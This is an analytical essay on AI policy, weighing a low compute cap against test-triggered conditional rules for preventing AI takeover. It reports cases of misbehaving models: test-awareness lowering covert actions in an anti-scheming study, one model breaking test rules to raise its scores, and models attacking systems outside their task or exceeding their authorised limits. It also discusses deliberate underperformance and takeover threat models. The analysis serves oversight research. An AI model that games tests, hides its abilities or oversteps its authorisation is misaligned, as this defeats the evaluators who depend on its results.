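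Better tools nearly doubled one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, and the gain can be larger. The CyberSecEval 2 paper, which introduced a set of hacking tasks, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a better set-up from researchers at Google, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several.

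Users also keep finding better instructions and tools after a model's release, so a model can show a new ability months after passing its tests. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skills from what it reads while working.

If the worry is misuse, testers only have to be better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. They can give themselves an advantage, for example by testing a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle, though they say current tests fall well short, and the advantage disappears if someone steals the model. If the worry is a misaligned system, testers have to find whatever the system itself could do, and it might use its abilities much better than they can.

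If many skilled people with large budgets can't get a model to do something, it probably can't do it, at least with the tools available at the time. Barnett and Thiergart therefore go too far when they say that a failed test provides no strong evidence on its own that a model lacks an ability. Testers also had a reasonable record while models were clearly weak. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that slightly improved versions were unlikely to be dangerous through automated research or by copying themselves, and its later test of one such version, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was in line with the existing trend. But these judgments are hardest to make when a model might be close to a dangerous level, which is when a conditional policy depends on them.

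### Models that recognise a test

Barnett and Thiergart warned in 2024 that a misaligned model might notice a test and deliberately do badly. Researchers have since found that models often do notice. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information that it ought to report. The share of tests in which it took a covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they removed it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

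GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave to METR for testing before its release, also showed substantial awareness of its surroundings and reasoned about the test environment. In its June 2026 summary, METR was still somewhat reassured, because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR thought OpenAI would therefore probably notice worse tendencies too. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. METR added that testers can't settle this with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

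On this reasoning, a clean result is ambiguous. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra never did. Later that month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported results that ranked the two models in the opposite order. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's protective filters against hacking switched off, completed an attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

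The two tests were set up differently, and the institute counted completed attacks while OpenAI counted attempts. A more skilled model could complete more attacks without attempting more. Even so, someone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have been far too confident that Astra stays within its task.

Testers have partial remedies. They can retrain a model on examples of a dangerous task, which should overcome deliberate underperformance, but only for skills that humans can demonstrate. They can also test whether a model does harm when it appears to be unobserved. Harmful behaviour in such a test reveals a bad tendency, but a model may behave well only because it recognised the test.

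### When the tasks are too easy

To measure a model's ability, testers need some tasks that it fails. METR's best-known metric, the 50% time horizon, depends on such failures. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model's chance of success falls to 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled newcomer two hours.

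By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that the best models failed. Its set had 228 tasks. METR classed 31 of them as eight hours or longer and noted in March that none was over 30 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) describes the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

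The following month METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and got three incompatible estimates, depending on how it treated runs in which the model broke the rules of the tests to get better scores. The model did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software.

| Treatment of the rule-breaking runs | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
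| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removed all the data on several long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI suggested that it wasn't far ahead of existing models. That conclusion may well be right, but it didn't come from METR's own test, which had failed to produce a usable number. METR says the public shouldn't rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that drew on confidential information.

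Supporters of conditional policies can reply that 16 hours is the limit of one set of tasks, and that testers can write harder ones, as METR has done. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer, and some call for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. So the harder tasks can still separate strong models from capable humans.

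New tasks stay useful for only a limited time, though. If horizons double every four months, a task set has to include tasks eight times as long to last another year. Testing long tasks on people is expensive, and measuring models is already slow. METR says one measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without figures.

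### Tests that overstate what models can do

The errors described so far would make a model look weaker than it is. Tests can also make models look stronger than they are, because most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the results mean little because the tasks are too unrealistic and the sample of human testers is too small and biased. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and has found that models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

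Company data support the criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete real research tasks inside the company without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. It was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. On METR's tasks, however, the best models of the spring succeeded about half the time on work that would take a person 12 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam concludes that forecasts based on such tests dramatically overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening.

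If the aim is to avoid takeover, overestimating a model's abilities does less harm than underestimating them, because it raises the alarm too early rather than too late. A regulator can tolerate some false alarms, although companies will press to relax a rule that keeps producing them. Overestimates in one field also do not cancel underestimates in another. A model can be poor at writing a company's internal software and still be much better at hacking than its testers realise.

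### The Astra decisions

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence so far that testing can work. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

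On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra met the threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert advice. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions during training and evaluation. On 1 September it said that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released a version with stronger protections against misuse, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

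OpenAI had written the threshold years earlier, found that a model might have crossed it, and tightened its controls before anyone outside the company could use the model. Acting on "cannot rule out" also sensibly answered Barnett and Thiergart's point about lower bounds, because the company didn't wait for proof. Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), goes further and argues that developers should halt whenever they can't justify the assumptions behind their tests, even if the tests reveal no danger.

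The Astra case also shows how late such a finding can come, since testers were still learning what the model could do less than a month before its release. OpenAI had released its first model at the next level down, High, only about seven months earlier, in February. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, in case the model had seen the older ones in training. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

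The UK AI Security Institute's tests also picked up the rise. In its results up to May 2026, published in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, models' hacking ability was running ahead of the earlier trend. Testers who can see a trend steepen are measuring something real, even if they can't predict where it will lead.

Testing also exposed bad tendencies in OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, after internal tests in which it had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. The tests led OpenAI to give up a product it could have sold, but the company continued the line of development. By November its researchers were discussing the ideas behind a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты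 OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

### Tests that come after training

OpenAI tested both models when most of their training was over. This is early enough to guard against misuse, because criminals can't use a model before its release unless they steal it. A developer that finds a dangerous ability before then can add safeguards or decide not to release the model. Supporters of conditional policies can count the Astra decisions as successes on those grounds.

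Measuring the danger may come too late to prevent a takeover. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a powerful misaligned model could cause a loss of control while its developer was still training it or using it internally. OpenAI partly accepts this in its plans for Astra, where it treats unauthorised actions by the model as a risk during development as well as after release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test. Proponents of a cap prefer to limit compute largely because a developer knows how much a training run will use before it begins.

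A developer can narrow the gap by testing partly trained versions of a model. This works only if the tests detect a weaker ability that appears before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow so closely that it arrives before the next test, or the two may appear together, for instance because a single improvement in training methods produces both. Frequent testing helps only with the first problem.

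Companies also use models internally that outsiders have never seen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. Staff using the most capable one said it made them about 12 times as productive. An agency that tested only models awaiting release would have been several months behind.

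People can be slow to recognise even a warning sign they chose in advance, as Anthropic's measurements of its own research show. The company has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that in August the company reported that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company and estimated in November that Anthropic's progress on tests since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI had caused most of the increase. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and METR's team had not expected much acceleration.

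If METR is right, the change began about a year before anyone published a careful estimate of it. This weakens the idea that a company would quickly notice automated research in its daily work. The finding is uncertain, however, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and METR has access to companies only with their permission. The estimate also covers tasks with clear answers, on which models do best. Anthropic may have been correct in August and crossed the line afterwards. Conditional policies rely heavily on this sign, yet two informed parties could disagree about whether it had appeared.

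### How much warning is enough

People need time to run tests, agree on what the results mean and respond. If models keep improving in the meantime, a policy must take effect below the dangerous level. The size of the gap depends on the response time, t, and the time the horizon takes to double, d, because the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) before the response is complete.

METR's original chart showed horizons doubling about every four months. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. If testing and response take six months, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold in that time at the four-month rate and about fourfold at the 89-day rate. The table gives the growth for other delays.

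| Time to test and respond | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 17 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | about 290 times |

The first row might be realistic for a company that can act alone. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding about Astra, and it had already tightened its controls. The last two rows are more realistic if the response is an international agreement that governments start to negotiate only when the sign appears.

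Measurement error adds to the margin. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a policy with a six-month delay would need a margin of about six to eight times to allow for an underestimate. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when its horizon reaches a month of human work, or 160 hours. The alarm would have to go off when the measured horizon was between about 19 and 28 hours. METR's older tasks couldn't reliably distinguish horizons in that range.

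The response time matters in this way only if training continues. If a developer stops at the first unclear result, its own models are frozen and only its competitors' models keep growing. Supporters of conditional policies therefore have a good reason to demand an immediate halt while testers investigate. But the margin is too small if the danger is automated research, because that would speed up progress during the delay. If it cut the doubling time from four months to two, six months would bring an eightfold increase instead of a 2.8-fold one.

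Time horizons are also an imperfect scale for this kind of calculation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises more regularly with task length, so the problem mainly affects comparisons with older models. Nobody knows what horizon, if any, corresponds to the danger threshold. A regulator could widen the margin to allow for that, but a wider margin brings the alarm closer to what existing models can do.

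## Does an unknown threshold justify staying far below it?

Suppose proponents of a cap are right that nobody can locate the danger threshold, that crossing it could be irreversible, and that tests may not give enough warning. That alone doesn't justify a cap far below the threshold, because a low cap has drawbacks too. MIRI accepts this, writing that the main goal is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe, and that too low a limit would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". A simple model helps show when the risk outweighs that value.

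### A model of the choice

Let x be the cap, counted in powers of ten of training compute, with x = 0 at the estimate for Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP). At x = 1 the cap is ten times higher. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is at about x = −2.7. The model has four other quantities:

- F(x) is the probability that the danger threshold lies at or below x, meaning that a run of that size, with today's methods, would produce a system able to take control.
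- f(x) is the density of that probability, or how fast F rises per power of ten.
- b is the value of having one more power of ten now rather than later.
- L is the loss from crossing the threshold.

L is the average loss across the possible outcomes of crossing the threshold. Someone who thinks a system past the threshold has a one-in-ten chance of taking control should count only a tenth of the loss from a takeover. The value b covers only the delay, because a government could raise the cap later. For a permanent cap, b would be much larger.

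Raising the cap by a small amount dx brings a gain of b × dx. It also adds f(x) × dx to the probability of a crossing, at an expected cost of L × f(x) × dx. So a government should raise the cap only while

b > L × f(x)

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the five powers of ten above Grok 4. Then f(x) is 0.2, and one more step is worth taking only if b exceeds 20% of L. If L includes most of what people value about the future, having stronger models a few years early would have to be worth more than a fifth of that. Hardly anyone would value it so highly, so on these assumptions the cap should stay at the scale of the largest run so far.

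Because f(x) is the same throughout the range, the simple rule leads to taking either every step or none. If b were 19% of L, the cap would stay at x = 0. If b were 21% of L, the government would raise the cap through all five powers of ten, although it would then be certain to cross the threshold. The rule gives this result because it includes the gain from a fourth step even if the first step has already led to a takeover. A government that moves one step at a time should instead use the chance that the next step crosses the threshold, given that no earlier one did. This is the hazard rate, f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

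Liski and Salanié (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, work out this version for any harm that starts when some quantity passes an unknown level. If people notice a crossing at once, a planner who starts low should go on until the gain from another step equals the hazard rate times the damage, then stay there. Each safe step leaves a smaller range where the threshold could be, so the next step is riskier. If the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of five powers of ten, the hazard rate after x safe steps is 1/(5 − x), which is 20% at the start and 50% after three steps. If the gain b were half the damage L, the planner would take three steps and stop.

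If the hazard rate is constant, for example if every step carries a 10% chance of crossing the threshold however many have gone well, the planner should again either never start or never stop. The same is true if the planner thinks each safe step makes the next one safer, because any reason to take the first step then applies more strongly to the second.

### Changing the prior and the loss

The table shows how likely each further tenfold increase in training compute is to cross the threshold if no earlier increase has crossed it. The bell curve is the earlier guess about transformative AI, centred on 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. It is only a stand-in for beliefs about the danger threshold, and the table leaves out thresholds below Grok 4's scale.

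| Belief about the threshold | 1st step | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely across five powers of ten | 20% | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| Equally likely across ten powers of ten | 10% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| Bell curve around 10^32 FLOP | 4% | 6% | 10% | 14% | 19% |
| Same risk at every step | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A step is worth taking only if b exceeds the percentage of L shown. Even with the bell curve, the first step would have to be worth about 4% of L. If L is the loss of humanity's future, all four beliefs lead to stopping at the frontier.

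Spreading the probability over ten powers of ten instead of five halves the risk of the first step. So greater ignorance can be a reason for less caution, if it means thinking the threshold might be very far away. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) found the same for global warming. Lemoine and Traeger assumed that the climate would change permanently at some unknown temperature, equally likely to be anywhere between the highest yet reached and an upper bound. With the bound at 3°C, the best carbon tax for 2015 was as high as $16.50 a tonne. As they raised the bound, the tax fell toward the roughly $10 they calculated for a climate without a tipping point.

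What "equally likely" means also depends on the choice of scale. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any number of FLOP between Grok 4's and 100,000 times as many, the chance that it lies within the first tenfold increase is about 0.009%, compared with 20% if the powers of ten are equally likely. The scale in powers of ten is easier to defend, because models have tended to improve by similar amounts each time developers multiply the compute by the same factor. But that is a judgement about AI, which doesn't follow from ignorance of the threshold alone.

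The loss matters at least as much. The next table applies the simple rule to the whole bell curve, including thresholds below Grok 4's scale.

| L as a multiple of b | Cap (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10^29 | about 1,000 times higher |
| 30 | 10^27 | twice as high |
| 100 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1/33 |
| 260 | 10^24 | 1/500 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10^22 | 1/12,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^20 | less than a millionth |

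MIRI's cap is the right one on this prior if crossing the threshold would be about 260 times as bad as waiting for the next power of ten. That isn't an extreme ratio for something that might end civilisation. However, the low caps all depend on the small probability that the bell curve puts below Grok 4. If the threshold must lie in the five powers of ten above Grok 4, f(x) is zero below Grok 4, and no finite loss would justify a cap lower than the frontier.

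### What economists found about unknown tipping points

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly for environmental damage. The model leaves out a reason for caution that Arrow and Fisher described in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers the development of wild land. If development is irreversible and people will know more about its consequences later, waiting has an extra value, called quasi-option value, because they can then decide with better information. The OECD explains that this argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

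Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not development went ahead. This is only partly true for AI, because under a cap researchers could keep studying existing models but not larger ones. So a cap has quasi-option value to the extent that research on smaller or older models would help people control stronger ones.

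*Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) models a manager who pumps water from an aquifer that becomes useless if its level drops too far, for instance because salt water gets in. A manager who knew the critical level would move toward a single best water level from any starting point. When the critical level is unknown, there is a range of water levels at which the best plan is to pump only as much as nature replaces. In the paper's worked example, that range covers about 40% of the levels at which a fully informed manager would lower the water further.

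The manager does best to keep the aquifer at its present level, because salt water can enter only if the level falls below its lowest point so far. Pumping it lower risks the whole resource, but that risk is no reason to refill the aquifer, since the present level has proved safe. This supports capping AI training at the frontier, but not far below it.

Lemoine and Traeger reached a milder conclusion: in their main case, the possibility of a climate tipping point raised the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45%, and the economy kept emitting. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger 2014), the later journal version, reports that tipping points lower the best peak temperature by up to half a degree. The response is modest because their tipping points make warming worse or longer-lasting but leave a functioning economy. An AI takeover would do far more damage, so their figures are no guide to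 an AI cap. The structure of their model still applies, because their policymaker also learns that there are no thresholds at temperatures the world has already reached.

Environmental scientists have gone further and set limits below present levels. In *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity* (2009), Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries, which are limits on human pressure on systems such as the climate and the oceans. Where there was evidence of a threshold, they placed the boundary at a "safe" distance from it. They acknowledge that choosing the distance is a value judgement and say they chose conservatively. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Table of the nine planetary boundaries* puts the carbon dioxide boundary at 350 parts per million, the bottom of an uncertain zone that extends to 550. The air already held about 385, according to *Planetary boundaries and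 big tent science*. The Centre's *A safe operating space for humanity* (2010) reports that humanity had crossed three of the nine boundaries by the time the 2009 article appeared.

This is a good precedent for setting a limit at the cautious end of the uncertain range, and for setting it below the present level. But it depends on delayed effects. Ice sheets take centuries to respond to warming, so their survival at 385 parts per million of carbon dioxide is poor evidence that 385 is safe, and reducing the level may still save them. Scientists can also study ancient climates in which the air held more carbon dioxide. A low cap on AI needs a similar reason to distrust the safety record of existing models.

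### Would the same reasoning have forbidden every earlier model?

The danger threshold was also unknown in 2020. A regulator who followed this reasoning then might have banned GPT-3 and blocked the chatbots and coding tools that came later, none of which has taken control from humans. People have some reason to doubt an argument that would have been wrong every time so far.

Part of the reply is that the risk has risen with scale. On the bell curve, f(x) is 0.05% per power of ten at 10^22 FLOP, 0.4% at MIRI's cap, 1.1% at GPT-4's scale and 2.8% at Grok 4's. Someone who thought L was 50 times b would have allowed GPT-4 and forbidden Grok 4. The objection is stronger against people who put L at thousands of times b, since they would have stopped before GPT-3.

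A ban can be reasonable even if it proves unnecessary. Five out of six people who play one round of Russian roulette survive, but refusing to play is still sensible. Several safe steps are only weak evidence against a pessimist. If each tenfold increase in training compute carried a 20% risk of disaster, there would still be a 41% chance of four safe increases in a row. The chance of ten in a row would be 11%, so ten safe increases would be stronger evidence against the pessimist.

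### Very large losses and other dangers

If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, no gain can justify any training run with the slightest chance of causing it. A government would have to forbid even tiny runs, because nobody can show that the chance is exactly zero. It would also have to reject the cap if enforcing it could start a war that wiped out humanity. An infinite L is therefore no use for choosing a policy, and the case for a cap has to rest on a large but finite loss.

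A large finite loss raises a similar difficulty, because AI might also help to prevent other catastrophes. Suppose that another power of ten would reduce the chance of some equally bad disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, by r. A government should then raise the cap if

f(x) < b/L + r

When L is enormous, b/L is close to zero, and the decision depends on whether f(x) is larger than r. Increasing L further does not strengthen the case for the cap. On the bell curve, the next tenfold increase would have to cut other catastrophic risks by about four percentage points to be worth taking for that reason alone.

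This is a version of an old complaint about the precautionary principle, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration and says that governments needn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong forms of the principle forbid every option, because doing nothing is risky too. Proponents of a cap can answer that the risks differ in size. Scher and colleagues think that humanity could probably survive the other disasters they list, which makes r small. That is plausible, but it is a factual claim, and the precautionary principle doesn't establish it. A cap could also increase some dangers, for example by provoking conflict over enforcement or leaving the lead to developers outside the agreement.

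### Nobody can justify the prior

All of these results depend on f(x), and nobody has good evidence for it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider estimates of AI risk in general highly unreliable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they recommend that companies state how much risk they would accept, and use this to inform decisions but not to settle them.

Even a government that refuses to choose a prior acts as if f(x) were smaller than b/L when it permits a larger run, and as if f(x) were larger when it forbids one. The model is more useful for finding out what someone must believe to support a given cap than for calculating the right cap. Someone who thinks L is 1,000 times b and wants no limit on the next tenfold increase must believe that the chance of crossing the threshold is below 0.1%. It is hard to see what evidence could support so much confidence.

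Safety standards in other industries allow a rough check that needs no estimate of b. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year for each plant. The compute of frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes roughly 17 months, and the bell curve's 4% is nearly 3% a year. Even if only one crossing in a hundred led to a takeover, the annual risk would be almost three times the nuclear limit, and it would fall on everyone. The comparison is weak because engineers base nuclear estimates on tests and past failures, whereas the 4% comes from a guess.

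People might also want extra caution because the odds are unknown. Lemoine and Traeger tested this by modeling a policymaker who dislikes unknown odds more than known ones. Even an extreme dislike raised the best carbon tax for 2015 by only about 6%. A larger potential loss might change that, but in their model the size of the disaster and the range of possible thresholds mattered more than the policymaker's attitude to unknown odds.

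### The models that have already been trained

The calculations so far that produce a low cap ignore the fact that developers have trained models at Grok 4's scale and none of those models has taken control. If people would notice at once when a model crossed the danger threshold, the threshold for today's methods must be above x = 0. Then f(x) is zero everywhere below the frontier, and raising the cap from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP to Grok 4's scale brings a gain with no added risk. Not knowing the threshold is therefore a reason to stop at the frontier rather than go back below it.

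MIRI's own explanation of its cap is open to this objection. MIRI hopes that the unacceptable level of capability is higher than that of the best existing AI but isn't sure how much higher, and it recommends staying below the frontier "because of this uncertainty". Uncertainty about how far ahead the danger lies is a good reason to slow down or stop, but it doesn't make the capability levels already reached dangerous, so it gives no reason to retreat below them.

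There is also more evidence of safety at the smaller scales that MIRI would forbid than at the frontier. Developers had trained at least 50 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. If each run had carried an independent 5% risk of takeover, the chance of all 50 being harmless would have been less than 8%. The runs had a lot in common, so they provide less evidence than 50 independent tests would, but they still provide some. Far fewer models exist at Grok 4's scale.

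A system could be past the threshold without anyone noticing, because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a hidden threshold beyond which a catastrophe becomes more likely but doesn't happen immediately. In that case, years without a catastrophe suggest that the threshold still lies ahead if activity rose long ago and then levelled off, but they provide almost no evidence if activity rose sharply only recently.

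Frontier training has grown quickly, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the newest models are safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold, and that a model past it has a 50% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. After a month without one, the chance that the model has crossed is still 19%. It falls to 11% after a year and about 3% after three years. GPT-4, which used about 20 times the training compute that MIRI's cap would allow, came out more than three years ago. The possibility of a hidden crossing is therefore a reason to doubt the safety of the newest and largest models, but a weaker reason to forbid new ones of GPT-4's size.

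A lower cap would also do little if training had already crossed the threshold. Liski and Salanié compare a planner in this position to a skater on thin ice, who can turn back after the first crack and be closer to shore when the ice breaks. In their model, turning back is worthwhile only if it reduces the eventual damage. Takeover looks more like a case where the loss is the same either way, because a limit on new training doesn't make an existing dangerous system less harmful. Shutting that system down would, but MIRI's draft lets owners keep running their existing models. Guillouet and Martimort find that a planner who becomes nearly certain of having passed the threshold should become less cautious, since holding back then protects little.

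When it is hard to tell whether a threshold has been crossed, the best policy may be a limit that changes over time. Tankov (2025) analysed climate policy under an uncertain tipping point that people can detect only imperfectly, and found that policy should alternate between strict and weak periods as the perceived risk changes. Governments would find it hard to run an AI treaty this way, because each change might need a new agreement.

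The climate models include one case in which staying within tested territory requires a limit that falls over time. In Lemoine and Traeger's full model, warming lags behind emissions, and the temperature peaks only after the amount of carbon dioxide in the air has started to fall. If a policymaker held carbon dioxide constant, the temperature would keep rising into untested territory. A fixed limit on training compute has the same defect if better methods keep making runs of the same size more capable, because past models have shown a level of ability to be safe, rather than a number of FLOP.

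So, in addition to ignorance and irreversibility, the case for a cap far below the frontier must assume that a future training run no larger than those already completed could produce a system past the danger threshold, even though the earlier runs did not.

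## Why set the limit below systems that already exist?

Advocates of a low cap expect future training runs to produce more capable systems than past runs of the same size, because training methods keep improving and developers can make a model more capable after its first large training run. They also worry that existing models are close to doing AI research without human help.

### Two years of better methods

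Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out, a developer who needed 10,000 H100s to train a model in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The best legal model under a cap therefore keeps improving. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two years will produce a model as capable as a run of g² × 10^24 FLOP would produce today.

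Estimates of g differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the threefold figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates sixfold, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold as a best guess. Aaron Scher, a co-author of the draft treaty, calculated both sixteenfold and sixtyfold from the same data in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

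The table applies each rate for two years to MIRI's cap and to a cap at the scale of Grok 4. The last two columns show how large a run a developer would need today to get the same ability.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^27 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^28 |
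| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 10^26 | 5 × 10^28 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^29 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^30 |

MIRI's cap is about one five-hundredth of Grok 4's scale, so methods would have to improve about 22-fold a year to close the gap in two years. At every rate except the highest, the cap would still keep new models below Grok 4's scale after that time. Scher's overall guess, which also takes other research into account, is twentyfold a year. At that rate, the gap would nearly close by the time the treaty took effect. A cap at Grok 4's scale would start with no margin, so even threefold progress a year would permit, after two years, the equivalent of a run nine times larger than any with a published estimate.

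### How researchers measure the rate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from the scaling law that links a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. It treats better techniques as if they increased the model's size and training data by fixed percentages each year. The researchers fitted those percentages to language models from 2012 to 2023. Their estimate covers only pre-training and assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times too high. One of the paper's authors, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that this objection is potentially devastating.

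Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of loss. They combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much ability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k required models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way, and there was enough data for only three generations of Meta's Llama models. Their average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Each year's rise increased ability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

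The answer depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Two of the Llama generations imply progress of four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. Allowing for error in each, the estimates range from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

Scher took a dozen levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, and identified the models that had reached each level with the least compute so far. He fitted a line through those models to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach that level fell. The median rate was sixteenfold a year, and an average using his own weights was about sixtyfold. Rates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold.

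Such extreme results come from fitting trends to very few models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that were a monthly trend, the yearly efficiency gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

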